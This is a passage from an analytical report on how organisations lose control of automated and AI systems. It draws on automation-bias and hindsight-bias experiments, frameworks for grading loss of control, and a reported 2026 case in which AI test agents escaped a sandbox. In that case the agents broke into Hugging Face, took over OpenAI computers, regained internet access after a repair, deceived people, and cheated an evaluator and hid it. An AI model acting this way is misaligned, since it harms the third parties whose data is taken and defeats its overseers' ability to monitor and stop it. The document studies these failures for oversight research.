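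The two accounts do not conflict much, because a company can have many rules and reviews and still be unable to trace a particular number through its systems. The document is good evidence because the people who wrote it knew the systems and were writing for colleagues, like the Fujitsu engineers who wrote up Horizon's faults. But they were also asking for changes and investment, which would have given them a reason to describe the problem starkly. They were writing about advertising, so their judgement may not hold for the rest of the company. The failure they described was partial. Facebook could have switched off an advertising product at any time, but it could not be sure what its products were doing with the data, or enforce a rule about how they used it.

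The engineers had wanted to have a version of the advertising system ready for Europe by January 2022 in which users could opt out of nearly all use of their data. Facebook had not launched this version when Motherboard published the document later that year.

### Counting AI agent incidents

Counts of AI agents acting outside their limits are newer and harder to interpret. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it alleged that the company had privately acknowledged to the attorney general that it "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times in tests. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state claims this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. A month earlier, Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* put the number of published cases at 19.

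The figure of 80 comes from a legal complaint, in which the plaintiff, who wants to win the case, reports what OpenAI told them in private. OpenAI replied through NPR that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it was cooperating with the attorney general. In the reply NPR quotes, OpenAI does not dispute the number. An admission to an investigator is fairly strong evidence that something happened about 80 times, but much weaker evidence of what happened.

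The main uncertainty is what counts as "lost control". A strict rule might include an agent that reached a forbidden website for ten seconds before an automatic block stopped it, although OpenAI would have kept control in the sense used here. The total also depends on the unit. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one loss of control, as one for each of several stages, or as 700. Two companies could therefore report 5 and 500 after identical events.

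Dividing the 80 cases by the number of runs would not help much, because in most runs an agent probably has neither a reason to leave its limits nor a way to do so. OpenAI was searching billions of test and training runs that summer, and 80 cases in one billion runs would be one in 12.5 million, which sounds very safe. It would be better to divide by the number of runs in which an agent met a barrier and had tools that could get around it, but no company has published that number. The count of cases is also incomplete, since it can include only what OpenAI had found. For nearly eight weeks it would have left out the break-in at the Medicare portal.

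The difference between 19 and 80 may reflect a lower threshold for the attorney general, cases that OpenAI was still investigating, or a choice not to disclose some of them. The legal case could clarify this if the court makes the underlying records public. Until then, ranking AI companies by reported incidents would penalise the more thorough and open ones, as ranking Cloudflare and AWS by their outage lists would.

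Surveys can be even weaker evidence than companies' own disclosures. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported a survey in September 2026. According to its headline, the agents had also affected the firms' business or customers. The result can hardly apply to all British firms, since most are very small and many run no agents. "Rogue" could describe anything from an agent that broke into another company to a customer service program that quoted the wrong delivery date. If a pollster asked 1,000 managers whether an agent had ever done something unexpected that affected the business, 550 might say yes. If the question were whether an agent had kept acting after staff tried to stop it, 10 might say yes. Companies that sell tools for managing agents often commission such surveys, and they have little reason to prefer the narrower question.

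### Whether compliance can grow while control shrinks

Audits mostly examine whether an organisation has the right committees, records and procedures. Their results would be misleading if the procedures themselves weakened control, and Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, thinks this can happen with AI. He argues that as rules multiply, a firm spreads authority over its AI among compliance, legal, security and technical staff until no one can act alone. In his account, the firm also sets up ethics committees that cannot block a release, and it buys models from outside suppliers, so it stays accountable for systems it cannot inspect or change. Decisions stall because each needs several approvals.

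Each new approval adds to the time needed to decide in the inequality for control in time, as the manager's permission did in the invented payments example. More paperwork also does not guarantee a better decision, as TSB's board found with its migration.

Frimpong's paper is conceptual. He presents its propositions as ideas for future research and does not claim that the inversion happens everywhere. The inversion would be hard to test because regulators tend to add rules where firms have already lost control, so the most heavily regulated firms could have the least control even if every rule had helped. Researchers would need to follow the same firms over time and measure how quickly they can detect and stop a fault before and after a new rule.

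GovAssure left out legacy systems, which its standards did not fit, so the government could have reported rising compliance scores while knowing little about many of its riskiest systems. But when the government cut the paperwork on legacy systems in 2025, it lost its only regular account of them. Some rules also add control directly. For example, the United States requires brokers to block orders over a limit automatically, which takes no one's time on the day of a failure.

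## Experiments and exercises

An auditor can check that a firm has an alarm and someone to watch it, but usually cannot tell whether that person would notice if the alarm failed. Researchers can find out by causing the failure. They then know what went wrong and when, and can compare people who have an automated aid with people who do not. Experiments can help answer whether people can supervise automation, and whether people who know how an event ended can judge how foreseeable it was. Both questions come up after most failures. Firms and regulators also stage failures in real organisations to practise recovering from them.

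### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends most of the time watching a machine that works, then has to take over when something goes wrong. That is when the job needs the most skill, but skills fade without use. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time to do this.

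Citing earlier experiments on attention, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert operators instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a firm installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, people cannot check its decisions in real time.

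Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and did not run an experiment. The argument is weaker for some systems than for others. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping costs little, and an automatic response, whatever it costs, where a failure takes only seconds. The hard cases are systems that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight or a bank's payments on payday.

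### Pilots surprised by their own autopilots

In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who later wrote about the AWS outage, studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along most of its route. The system has many modes and sometimes switches between them by itself, for example when the plane reaches a set altitude. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where a machine does something its operators did not expect and cannot explain.

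Sarter and Woods first collected pilots' reports of such problems and watched pilots in training. They then asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen already had experience of computerised cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had difficulty with some unusual ones, such as abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttles keep moving towards take-off power, so the levers advance again if the pilot pulls them back without first disconnecting the automation. Most of these pilots could operate the system, but their understanding of it was incomplete, and the gaps mattered only in unusual situations.

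The researchers chose situations that had confused other pilots, so the figure of 14 out of 20 does not show how often pilots get into trouble on real flights. But they also told the pilots not to hurry, and a real aborted take-off allows only seconds.

### Missing what the machine misses

A computer can also mislead people who have better information in front of them. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment conducted with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond to something. Across 100 events, the aid gave the right prompt 88 times, failed to prompt six times, and gave a false instruction six times. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The table gives the average number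 of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other figures in its column. Students without the aid had no false instructions to obey.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its false instructions. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better evidence is available. These students followed the aid even though, on average, they underestimated its reliability.

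The aid still did more good than harm in this experiment. It led to about 11.2 more correct responses where it worked and about 6.2 fewer where it failed. It would do net harm only if errors where it failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as errors where it worked (11.2 ÷ 6.2). A firm's alarms could easily do net harm if they catch familiar faults but miss unusual, more damaging ones.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students. Adding a second person to help watch did not reduce either kind of error, although that person also had arithmetic to do. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they must check. Teaching students about automation bias cut the average number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

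Professionals can perform poorly too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though five other indicators of fire were available. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown, which shows that people can know the right rule and still not apply it. The Post Office similarly trusted Horizon's figures over its subpostmasters' accounts.

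### People who supervise AI agents

The automated aid only gave prompts, while an AI agent does the work itself and hands over a finished result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that they missed in the other two. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

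Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often not the kind needed to expose the fault. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they looked at it and did not recognise the problem.

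Reviewing an agent's code before it joins a company's shared code works only if the reviewers do much better than these participants. They may well, since most participants described themselves as intermediate programmers. The seven advanced ones fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners 17%, though these groups are small. At least one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But hidden faults were also unusually common, appearing in a third of the tasks. Participants fixed 28% of them in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done, and reviewers who rarely meet a fault get fewer such reminders.

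The results partly fit the older pattern. People took a passed check as a sign that all was well, much as the students did with a silent aid. But nobody in the experiment wrote code without the agent, so it cannot show that the agent made people miss more. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers that comes closer to showing this. The teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed that an AI system had made it.

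*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people should supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs is a weak safeguard. Supervision would help with actions that take effect immediately, but the recommendation assumes that people can watch better than they can review. Bainbridge gives good reasons to doubt this, at least over an all-day session. The coding experiment also suggests that vigilance may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen one correct solution between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

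### Judging foreseeability after the event

After a failure, an investigator has to decide what staff should have foreseen. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing the outcome distorts this judgement. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several endings had been. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

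Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested what this does to judgements of blame. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris caught under it. Without an operator, it risked a flood that would cost $1 million. Under a common legal test, a precaution is reasonable if its cost B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by its size L:

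$$B < P \times L$$

With these figures, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year.

Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to have an operator, and others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided against one and a flood had followed. In the first group, 24% (6 of 25) thought the operator was a warranted precaution, compared with 57% (29 of 51) in the second.

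The students who judged beforehand were probably nearer the truth. A witness had said that the river reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%. If a preventable flood required both high water and something stuck under the bridge, it was less likely still. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may also underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, so part of the gap could be an error in foresight. A trial also prompts people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not.

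A related error, outcome bias, affects how people judge the quality of a decision rather than the probability of an event. Suppose two banks install the same update after the same tests, and one has an outage. An observer might agree that the risk was identical and still think worse of the manager at the bank that had the outage. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in 1988 by describing medical decisions and gambles to students, including what the person deciding had known. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well.

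In practice the two errors are hard to separate. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People thought harm had been more likely when they knew it had happened, and therefore judged the person responsible more negligent.

### How large hindsight bias is, and whether warnings help

The average hindsight effect is smaller than the drawbridge experiment suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, described there as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. On the usual conversion this is a correlation of about 0.19, close to the earlier result.

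A shift of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who do not. Even a modest shift can change many verdicts when they depend on a threshold. If estimates follow a bell curve and 24% are above the threshold before the shift, a shift of 0.39 would raise that share to about 38%. Reaching 57% would take a shift of about 0.88, more than twice the average. The students' estimates did not really follow a bell curve, so the comparison is rough, but 57% probably overstates the usual effect of hindsight.

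Warning people about hindsight bias seems to achieve little. In one version of the trial, the judge reminded students that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events might have gone. These students found the city liable 56% of the time, against 58% without the warning. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, urging people to try harder and rewarding unbiased answers had both failed in earlier experiments, but making people state reasons why something else might have happened had helped somewhat.

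JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* reports that Conklin (2022) significantly reduced hindsight bias by giving jurors a prompt before they heard the evidence. The judge in the drawbridge trial also gave a warning before the testimony, but it failed, so timing alone does not explain the different results. Professional training does not reliably prevent the bias either. Researchers have found it in surgeons and physicians, and Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes it in judges' rulings.

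### Practising failure in real organisations

Some technology firms deliberately cause failures in their own services. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Because any server may shut down on any day, engineers have to design services that keep working without it. Facebook's restart drills are another example of this practice.

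Bank regulators run exercises with many firms at once because banks depend on one another to settle payments. In November 2013, British banks and authorities rehearsed their response to an imagined cyber attack in an exercise called Waking Shark II. It revealed a gap that no bank could have found by testing itself alone, and the Bank of England's report recommended that the industry consider a single body to coordinate communication in a crisis.

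In 2024 the European Central Bank tested 109 banks on a scenario in which an attack had already got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered questions and submitted documents, but only 28 had to carry out a recovery test. The central bank concluded that banks had recovery plans but still needed to improve them. The 28 recovery tests are much better evidence of control than the 109 sets of documents, because documents are poor evidence that a system works, as was the case with TSB's 972-page memo about its platform.

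AI companies have begun to allow outsiders to run tests too, and METR's 2026 test inside one of them found gaps in its monitoring.

Drills can supply the total number of failures, including those handled successfully, which is missing from counts of public failures. For example, if a firm staged 50 server failures and recovered from 45 of them within its time limit, it would know that it controls about 90% of failures of that kind, which it couldn't learn by recording only real outages.

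### From a drill or a laboratory to a real failure

In an announced drill, staff are already watching, so they detect the problem almost immediately. The time they take to decide what to do and to stop the problem is more realistic. A surprise failure that a firm causes deliberately, as Netflix does, also tests detection, but the firm has to keep it small enough to survive a mistake, so it gives little information about the largest failures.

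Drills also cover only failures that somebody has imagined, as the outages at Facebook and TSB showed. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies, for instance by giving operators faults that the trainer knows about and they do not. If a firm repeats the same drill every year, it mostly tests how well its staff remember the previous one.

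Laboratory experiments are better evidence of why supervision fails than of how often it fails. The experimenters set the students' aid to fail in 12 of 100 events and gave a third of the coding tasks hidden faults, because they needed enough errors to count. Real systems usually fail less often, which probably makes people less attentive, but real staff know their systems, have more at stake and can ask a colleague. These differences have opposite effects on how many faults people catch, so 39% is not a usable estimate of the share a company's own reviewers would catch.

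Calculating from the 61% figure would be even riskier. If one reviewer misses 61% of faults, two reviewers would together miss 37% (0.61 × 0.61) only if their mistakes were independent. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, which suggests that two people watching the same machine do not make independent mistakes.

Researchers also tend to remove the tedium of real supervision from their experiments. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants oversaw an AI agent by watching a recording, partly to spare them long waits. That is sensible in an experiment, but waiting is a large part of the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

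A company could narrow the gap on its own by planting known faults in the code its agents submit and counting how many its reviewers find. Bainbridge thought that adding artificial failures to keep operators alert was a mistake, because the operators would stop trusting the system. That objection is serious in a control room, where an operator who distrusts a reliable instrument may do harm, but it has less force in code review, where the experiments suggest that people trust the agent's work too much.

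## How claims that control was lost are judged

Engineers used the phrase "loss of control" long before anyone applied it to AI, and they never settled on one meaning. A driver loses control when a car swings off its path, and American officials use the same words for unauthorised access to personal data. Writers on AI have added further meanings. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks reports of AI incidents in which control was lost. According to the Hindustan Times, it counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. Other writers use the phrase only for catastrophes from which humanity might never recover. People who agree on everything that happened in a 45-minute trading fault can therefore still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

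### Grading by damage

Apollo Research, which studies whether advanced AI models can deceive people or evade safety tests, has tried to put these events on one scale. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) first compares definitions of lost control and finds that even the two most widely backed conflict. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report counts only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2025 a coding agent wiped a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers that case, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the report's definition does not, because control was easy to regain.

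The researchers then reviewed 130 publications, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, and kept the 12 that were detailed enough for a cost estimate. They sorted these into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | A shopping agent buys something when its user asked only for the cheapest option |
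| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain with difficulty | In a scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can reverse | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues do not count a deviation as a loss of control. They separate the two by a cost threshold, which they took from a 2011 US government assessment and adjusted for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, but used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues defend their threshold mainly on the grounds that none of the 12 scenarios falls below it. This is weak support, because people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose disasters.

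Their scale converts a cost in dollars, C, into a score:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} C}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion, roughly the scale's figure for human extinction. The scale was designed for AI, but it can be applied to any failure with a monetary cost. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million scores 59, just under the dividing line at 62, though it is well above a $100 million threshold. Horizon scores slightly above 62 on redress payments alone, which come to more than $2 billion. By this measure, Horizon, a faulty accounting system from 1999, did more damage than most of what people now call loss of control over AI.

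That ranking seems fair, but the scale handles persistence badly. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used one cost estimate for both it and severity. A fault that loses $2 billion in an hour is therefore ranked the same as one that loses $2 billion over ten years, though the quick fault calls for an automatic block and the slow one for somebody who takes complaints seriously. The researchers acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure. They also warn that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and that some small deviations may be early signs of something worse.

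### Definitions with no minimum damage

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. It was published by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed. The definition doesn't mention damage, and failing at any one of the three is enough to meet it. Applying it also means judging whether people's control was reliable. On 19 July OpenAI's staff began stopping their agents within six hours of an alert, but three weeks earlier they had examined an alert and let the agents carry on, so the two cases are poor evidence that their control was reliable.

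*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adds the ability to reverse outcomes. It defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. In February 2026 the report called this state hypothetical, so its levels, from 0 to 5, grade the warning signs rather than the loss itself. In August the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put that summer's incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated cases outside the laboratory.

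Level 2 may be too low. The signs listed for Level 4 include three or more kinds of warning behaviour in a single case, widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The institute itself found three kinds of warning behaviour in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where an agent acquired resources without permission, deceived people and tried to manipulate them. The agent had created fake online identities to get malicious code into a public software project. Careful readers could place this test at Level 4 if they think one sign is enough, or at Level 2 if they think a case must show all of them.

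A test from military planning avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require proof that the machine meant to disobey. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, proposes that control has failed for an operation when the people accountable for it cannot prevent, interrupt or contain serious unauthorised actions in the time the mission allows. In the article's example, an operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments and sees confirmation on the screen, but a second agent keeps changing orders through another service. By contrast, the UK institute ended its test and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, so the article treats that case as unauthorised action followed by containment.

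This is close to the definition of control used here and has the same weakness, since someone still has to decide how much harm is serious.

### Which control action failed

Investigators can also ask which control action went wrong, rather than how bad the event was. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a hazard-analysis method that Nancy Leveson helped develop. An analyst lists the harms to prevent, diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, and then checks each control action for four kinds of error, all of which occur in the older cases.

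| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody took the action when it was necessary | OpenAI's on-call staff did not stop the test run on 27 June |
| Somebody took it when it did harm | Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked |
| Somebody took it at the wrong time | Fujitsu left a Horizon bug in place for years after branches had reported it |
| It lasted for the wrong length of time | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, before it had closed every route to the internet |

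The method identifies what to repair, which a score from 0 to 100 cannot do. The July restart, for example, shows the need for a rule about what staff must check before they resume a test. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to avoid with AI, because it can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

They also follow Leveson in arguing that control often decays long before an event exposes the weaknesses. On this account, it makes little sense to say that Knight lost control when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August 2012, because the firm's router had been unable to recognise a completed order since 2005.

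The method is limited as a way of judging claims because an analyst can find a faulty control action in almost any incident, including trivial ones. Barrett and colleagues also developed their AI version only for the simple case of people controlling a single system that contains AI. They left out agents that work together and the layers of management above the operators, both of which mattered in the Hugging Face incident.

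### Four questions for four cases

Since each approach leaves something out, it helps to put the same plain questions to different cases.

| Question | Knight Capital, 2012 | Horizon, from 1999 | AWS, 2025 | Hugging Face incident, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the organisation see what was happening? | It soon saw the unwanted trades but not their cause | Engineers saw some of the bugs, but the Post Office blamed subpostmasters | Yes, it found the cause in 50 minutes | Some OpenAI staff saw signs in May and June, but nobody noticed the break-in |
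| Could it stop it, and how fast? | Yes, in about 45 minutes | It had a fix for one bug in about a month, but another lasted for years | It restored the address in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the outage lasted about 14.5 hours | Yes, it stopped the first runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July |
| Could it undo the effects? | No, it lost more than $460 million | Only partly, and for many people years later | It restored the service but not its customers' lost business | Only partly, because the agents had already extracted private data |
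| Did an outsider have to tell it? | No | Yes, and it did not believe them | No | Partly, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own agents |

All four organisations lost some control, but in different ways. Knight could see that it was in trouble but had no automatic block. AWS understood the original fault within an hour but had never practised clearing the queues that followed. OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to.

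The Post Office is the worst case, although Horizon's failures were neither fast nor dramatic. Subpostmasters complained almost from the start, but the Post Office did not accept that its own records might be wrong, and without that an outsider's warning cannot restore control.

None of the four could fully undo the effects. Whether effects can be undone is therefore better evidence of the size of the harm than of whether the organisation had lost control. An organisation may be able to stop a system instantly but unable to reverse what the system has already done.

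### Whether OpenAI lost control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening", the Hindustan Times reports. He pointed to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and then took over computers inside OpenAI. Several facts support him. The agents went where nobody had authorised them to go, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. They were also back on the internet two days after staff finished repairing their server. The UN panel's wording clearly covers these events.

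Others think the phrase makes the software sound more capable than it is and excuses the company. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the industry's self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

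Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI and society, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. According to The Indian Express, they revised some of their assumptions after the 2026 incidents, accepting that companies had applied basic controls less well than the two had expected and that agents had become better at exploiting weaknesses in their environments. But they do not think humans are losing control of AI, because the agents were still trying to complete the tasks people had set, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

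The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) reports that the models never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers and that OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment. This is evidence against a loss of control, although the report describes the agents as having "gone rogue".

The critics seem right about June. The staff who assessed the alert on the 27th misjudged the danger, but they could still act. The case for a loss of control in July is much stronger, because people cannot use their power to stop a system if they do not know it has escaped. Anthropic and Meta had also missed breaches of their own, which they found only after OpenAI's disclosure led them to check, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*.

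### The word "rogue"

Much of the anger concerns the word "rogue", which suggests an agent with plans of its own. The researcher Eryk Salvaggio argues in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published by Cybernetic Forests, that such words assume intentions that the behaviour may not establish. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies change their descriptions to suit the moment, calling a system autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular but a tool that somebody misused when it is mundane, a practice she calls "responsibility laundering".

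Haggstrom's *Going rogue* replies to an article that had warned against using the term "going rogue" for an AI model's behaviour. He finds almost nothing wrong with the article's facts and agrees that the model was still trying to maximise its score on the test its engineers had set. But he thinks it is deeply misleading to say that the model did not go rogue, because it behaved much as the system does in the classic thought experiment about dangerous AI, which pursues the goal people gave it by means they never wanted. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* gives a small example, in which an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

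Molnar's objection applies better to "rogue" than to "loss of control". "The agent went rogue" describes something the software did, while "OpenAI lost control of its agents" describes something that happened to a company whose job was to prevent it, which raises the question of why it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies should be accountable for harm their agents cause, even if it is unintended.

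### Whether anything new happened

A third position is that control always comes in degrees, and that the 2026 incidents differ from older failures only in speed and reach. This view has merit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that in accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, systems exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes a reporter who called the July attack one of the first real examples of a loss-of-control scenario. That description can be true only if "loss of control" excludes the Knight and Horizon failures.

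The OpenAI incident was new because the system worked around a repair, which an ordinary software fault does not do. Its speed and reach were not exceptional. Knight's router broke its $2 million limit in less than a second, while OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's private data, and the AWS outage disrupted far more organisations than the agents did. The Institute for Security and Technology also reports that earlier models had met the same weakness in OpenAI's sandbox and given up. The sandbox had therefore looked adequate until OpenAI tested a more persistent model.

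The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes the incident as a normal accident in Charles Perrow's sense. That description fits the way agents combined one another's discoveries, but it fits less well with the fact that staff understood much of their first alert and carried on.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone had the full record, because they are about definitions. Whether a brief, contained episode counts as a loss of control depends on whether one uses the UN panel's wording or Apollo's threshold. Häggström agrees on the facts, which shows that the dispute over whether "rogue" requires a new goal is also about definitions. The same is true of whether an organisation controls a system that it could switch off but does not know it should.

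These choices still matter because the phrase now appears in law. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. A bill in the US Senate would define loss of control to include an AI system merely operating beyond its intended scope, which would seem to cover the shopping agent. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that treating all degrees of lost control alike risks overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones. Legislators could reasonably set a low threshold for what companies must report and a much higher one for emergency powers, but they would need two definitions.

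Other disagreements are about facts that can be checked. Russell said the agents took control of "a large part of OpenAI", whereas OpenAI described a group of computers. The outside investigation did not cover that takeover, but OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many machines were involved and what the agents could do with them.

The most important factual dispute is whether ordinary security would have been enough. Khlaaf thinks it would. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats neglected basic security as the default interpretation, but it is more concerned that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would do little to stop such agents if they learned to plan around it. The panel's summary of the evidence, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing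 Human Control*, reports that the agents had already cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

A company could test this by running the same persistent model on the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment with live monitoring. It could record how often the agents tried to get out, how often they succeeded, and whether they kept going after an order to stop. If they rarely got out, Khlaaf's diagnosis would look largely right, and most companies would know what to fix. If they kept defeating serious barriers, the case for slowing development of such models would be much stronger. The July escapes are weak evidence either way, because the barriers were poor and nobody was watching.

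## How claims of surprise are judged

After a failure, the people in charge often say that nobody could have seen it coming, and their critics reply that the warnings were plain. Both sides already know the outcome, and in experiments this knowledge makes people overestimate how foreseeable an event was. They may also be talking about different things, since a manager can be honestly surprised by the scale of a failure that some of the staff had expected.

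### Two kinds of surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of intelligence failures, distinguished situational surprise from fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is an unexpected event that fits the organisation's understanding of its system. A fundamental surprise shows that this understanding is wrong. Wears and Webb, in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, set out four differences that Lanir found between the two.

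| | Situational surprise | Fundamental surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Basic beliefs about the system | Survive | Collapse |
| What to watch for | People can list it in advance | Nobody can list it in advance |
| Effect of advance information | Lets people avert the event | Causes the surprise itself |
| Learning afterwards | Seems easy | Difficult |

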